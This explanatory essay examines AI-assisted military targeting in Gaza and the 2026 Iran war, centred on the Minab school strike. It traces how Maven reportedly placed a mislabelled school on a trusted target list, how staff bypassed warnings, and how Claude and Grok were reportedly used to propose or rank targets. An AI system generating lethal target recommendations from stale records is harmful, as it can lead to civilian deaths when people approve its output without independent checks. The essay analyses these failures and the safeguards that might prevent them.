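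The death records from Gaza don't show which deaths came from targets that software had proposed. In August 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported that an Israeli intelligence database listed about 8,900 named fighters as dead or probably dead by that May, when Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths. The database left out fighters whom Israel hadn't named, and the Israeli military disputed the reported figures.

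A program that tried to reduce harm in Gaza would also have needed better casualty forecasts. The +972 officers said that staff often estimated the number of people in a building from how many had lived there before the war and what share of the neighbourhood had left. If 20 people used to live in a building and 80 percent of the neighbourhood has left, the estimate is four. But if families from other areas have moved in, the real number could be 25, and the program would rank the strike as much safer than it is.

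A different goal would have changed the result most clearly with Where's Daddy?, the system that reportedly alerted operators when a man on the list arrived home. Operators could have used the same tracking data to learn when he left. Under a program meant to reduce harm, they would have looked for a chance to attack him away from his family, accepting some risk of losing him. On the view that the law already requires this wherever feasible, they would have done the same under a program built only to comply with the law.

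### The pace of the Iran war

American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran on the first day and 13,000 in total within a month, an average of about 430 a day, according to O'Connor (2026) in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. Hudson (2026) writes in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* that Maven supported almost all of some 13,500 American strikes. Klare notes that senior officials told reporters Maven had identified the most important targets and helped to choose weapons.

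Steven Feldstein, a former American diplomat, told O'Connor that militaries mainly use such systems for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". If he is right, the aim is to produce many targets, and the law and concern for civilians at most limit how far militaries pursue it. He also thinks leaders have confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. By late November the war was still inconclusive, and Iran was still attacking American forces in the region.

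Accounts of Claude's role in targeting conflict. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude, as part of Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Channel 4 News's *Inside Anthropic's battle with the Pentagon* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the military was using Claude extensively in Iran but that the model hadn't drawn up target lists, a claim the source had an interest in making. Both accounts could be true if Claude ranked or described targets that other parts of Maven had listed.

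According to a sworn account, Grok, the model made by Elon Musk's company xAI, also played a part in strikes on 2,000 targets in 96 hours, or about 500 a day. Its role could have been anything from summarizing reports to proposing the targets, and the number of targets doesn't show how many civilians the strikes killed.

### What Maven's accuracy figures measure

People who discuss AI's role in Iran often cite test results Bloomberg published in 2024, in which Maven identified tanks correctly 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Livingstone (2026), in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push*, repeated these figures a few weeks into the war. She also quoted a Ukrainian drone developer who said that automatic targeting finds less than half of real targets because the rest are camouflaged.

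These results were about two years old when the war began, and the models in Maven have changed since. They also don't include a false alarm rate, so they don't show how often Maven misidentified a bus as a tank.

The figures are also for a different task from the one that went wrong in Minab, the war's best-known strike on civilians. They measure accuracy at recognizing tanks in images, but the error in Minab seems to have been in a written record, so even a perfect tank detector would have made no difference.

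### How the school in Minab became a target

The Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a city in southern Iran, stood near a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. Years before the war, an American intelligence analyst wrote a note about changes at the site. According to The Decoder, which relays a Los Angeles Times report, investigators found that others had missed the note and that the military's systems didn't share information. The note was in a tool with no link to the target database, so the database kept the old description.

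Officers at Central Command then used that description, which came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, to create the coordinates for the strike, according to preliminary findings that the New York Times obtained and Futurism summarized. A Washington Post report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) also attributes the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list.

Maven reportedly became involved after this. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg investigation based on people involved in the military's internal review. They said that the records still labelled the school an IRGC facility and that Maven included the school in its recommended sites for the first day. They also said that some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much and that the system had cut work on target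 lists from hours to minutes.

Two safeguards then reportedly failed: staff bypassed warnings, and no civilian-harm specialist assessed the site. Bloomberg linked the specialists' absence partly to the cuts in their numbers.

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran found that the United States had relied on intelligence suggesting that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified it, according to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The leaks from the American inquiry don't emphasize this. The finding can be consistent with the old record, since if a source placed a commander at an IRGC site in Minab, an officer who looked up the site could have found the school listed as part of it. But the faulty intelligence could also be a separate error, and only the American files would show which came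 first.

On the morning of 28 February, two cruise missiles hit the school. According to the Gulf News article *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*, the mission concluded that the building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or damage from an attack on the compound nearby. It found no evidence of military use and considered the school clearly identifiable as a civilian building.

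### The evidence for and against a role for AI

Within days of the school strike in Iran, critics blamed AI, partly because the public dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon had just drawn attention to Claude. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that former officers and people familiar with the bombing campaign said people were responsible. Officials also told the New York Times that the bombing was ultimately human error whatever the inquiry found, although investigators were still examining whether AI or other software had contributed.

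An article in Lawfare also blames the Pentagon. It points out that American forces made similar mistakes without Claude, including a 2015 strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan that killed at least 42 people. Such mistakes can therefore happen without AI, but AI may still have contributed to this one.

David Petraeus, now retired from the Army, said in October that he believed AI had helped with targeting and that a person had made the final decision. Bloomberg's account is consistent with this. Its sources described people who approved a recommendation too readily. This is automation bias, which can occur only when a person makes the decision.

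AI probably did not create the original error, because the false label was in the data before Maven used it. Staff working by hand from the same database could have picked the same building. If Bloomberg's sources are right, Maven probably helped the error get through by putting the school on a list that people trusted and could approve in minutes. Those sources are anonymous, and some may want to shift blame to the software or away from it. A log of who opened the school's file, for how long, and what they saw would resolve much of this uncertainty.

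### What would have caught the mistake

The mission considered the failure to check the building a breach of the law, so the strike was not an example of a lawful attack killing civilians whom a more protective policy would have spared. A force that fully met its duty to verify targets would probably have found the school. But a program that only screens for legality doesn't carry out that duty, because it relies on information someone else has supplied about what a building is.

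| What reportedly went wrong | A program that screens for legality | A program that looks for the least harmful lawful option | Better data and more checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record described a military site | Would miss it and pass the strike | Would probably miss it and count nobody inside as a civilian | Would catch it if someone compared the record with recent images |
| The analyst's note was in a separate tool | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would catch it if the tools shared information |
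| Nobody verified that a commander was there | Would catch it only if it required a second source | Would catch it only if it required a second source | Would probably catch it |
| Staff trusted Maven's list too much | Could make it worse by adding a second approval | Could make it worse if users took a low casualty estimate as reassurance | Would help if reviewers used independent evidence |
| No civilian-harm specialist assessed the site | Would not require one | Might require one, depending on the design | Would help if there were enough specialists |

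A program built to reduce harm might still have saved the children by luck. If its data showed a military site with homes nearby, it might have recommended attacking at night, when fewer people would be in the streets. The school would then have been empty. Routinely choosing the less harmful time gives some protection even against unnoticed mistakes. However, planners might have rejected a night strike if they wanted to kill a commander who was supposedly there that morning.

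There should have been time to check the school's record. The United States decided when the war would begin, and the school was a fixed building whose record had been wrong for years, so someone could have checked it the month before.

Checking 1,000 targets would have taken time, though. At an hour per target, divided among the 16 specialists Central Command had wanted to keep, the work would have taken each of them about 63 hours. That is possible before a planned war but not during its first day. Software could have shortened the work by comparing every target with recent satellite images and public lists of schools, then sending the mismatches to people. Building such a program wouldn't require deciding how many civilian deaths are acceptable.

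If the bypassed warnings were about the age of the record, the software had flagged the problem, and the mistake was to let a user continue without resolving it. A stricter version could have blocked the strike until someone added newer evidence. But if a system blocks hundreds of targets over minor discrepancies, its users will have reason to demand a way around it, so the designers would have to reserve the block for serious problems, such as a target description nobody has confirmed for years.

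### The sports centre in Lamerd

The mission also examined a strike the same day in Lamerd, another Iranian city. It found reasonable grounds to believe that American Precision Strike Missiles had scattered tungsten pellets over a sports complex and homes, killing 22 civilians. Central Command denies launching any strike into the city that day.

If the mission is right about who fired the missiles, the choice of weapon may have mattered as well as the choice of target. A program that looked for less harmful options could have flagged the use of a weapon that spreads pellets over a residential area. Senior officials said that Maven helped to choose weapons in this war, but no public evidence connects it to Lamerd, so the strike can't currently be counted as an AI failure.

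### Why the death tolls differ

Published tolls for Minab range from just over 150 to at least 175. The higher numbers mostly appeared early:

- On 11 March, Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave at least 175.
- The next day, Michigan Public's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026) gave at least 165.
- Later that month, the chair of the UN mission spoke of more than 168, according to UN News (2026). Iranian state media also reported 168.
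- In July, Opinio Juris gave at least 157 dead, including 120 pupils and at least 26 staff, and at least 95 wounded.
- In September, the UN mission's report gave 157 dead, including 123 children.

The mission's September figure is probably the best to use, because it comes from an investigation and is more recent than the mission's March figure. Early counts after a bombing can count some people twice or include missing people who later turn up alive. That may explain why the total fell by 11, but the public accounts don't confirm it.

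Some of the other differences are smaller than they look. The 120 pupils and 26 staff account for all but 11 of the 157 deaths. Those 11 may have included visitors or children too young for the school, which would also be consistent with 123 children among the dead. The mission's combined minimum for Minab and Lamerd is 178. Subtracting the 22 deaths in Lamerd leaves 156, one fewer than its figure for the school alone. A separate UN letter in July mentioned at least 168 deaths, but as information the UN had received, not as a final count.

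All of these counts agree on the main point. The strike killed more than 150 people, and most of them were children.

### The unpublished investigation

President Trump first blamed Iran for the strike. By 11 March, a preliminary American inquiry had found that US forces were probably responsible, and the Pentagon opened a formal investigation. An Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an official who said the military had evidence almost immediately that something had hit the school site. In June, Trump cited an investigation when he said nobody had attacked the school on purpose.

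The formal investigation has produced no public report. The Jerusalem Post, citing CNN, reports in *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* that investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, but that the military delayed a related review of the intelligence. On 13 July, lawmakers demanded the findings, as Stewart and Ali (2026) report in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*.

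The UN mission reported on 17 September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In its view, American forces had known of a substantial risk that the building was civilian and attacked anyway, though they hadn't set out to kill children. The mission called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (quoted in Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*).

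The finding isn't legally binding. The White House dismissed the report, and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility because the administration had left the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission. In the news agencies' accounts, neither disputed the evidence about the building. The mission had no access to the Pentagon's investigation, so its conclusion about what American officers knew is less certain than its conclusion about what the missiles hit.

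On 13 October, Representative Jason Crow asked Pete Hegseth to state by 26 October when the public would see the Pentagon's findings. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November. As of early December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the findings.

The delay matters for later strikes as well as for accountability. In *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, Hudson criticizes the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule couldn't have saved the children in Minab, but American forces struck about 12,000 more targets over the following month, and some may have come from records as old as the school's. A pause limited to fixed targets with old records would have let staff check those records while strikes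 on launchers and other urgent targets continued.
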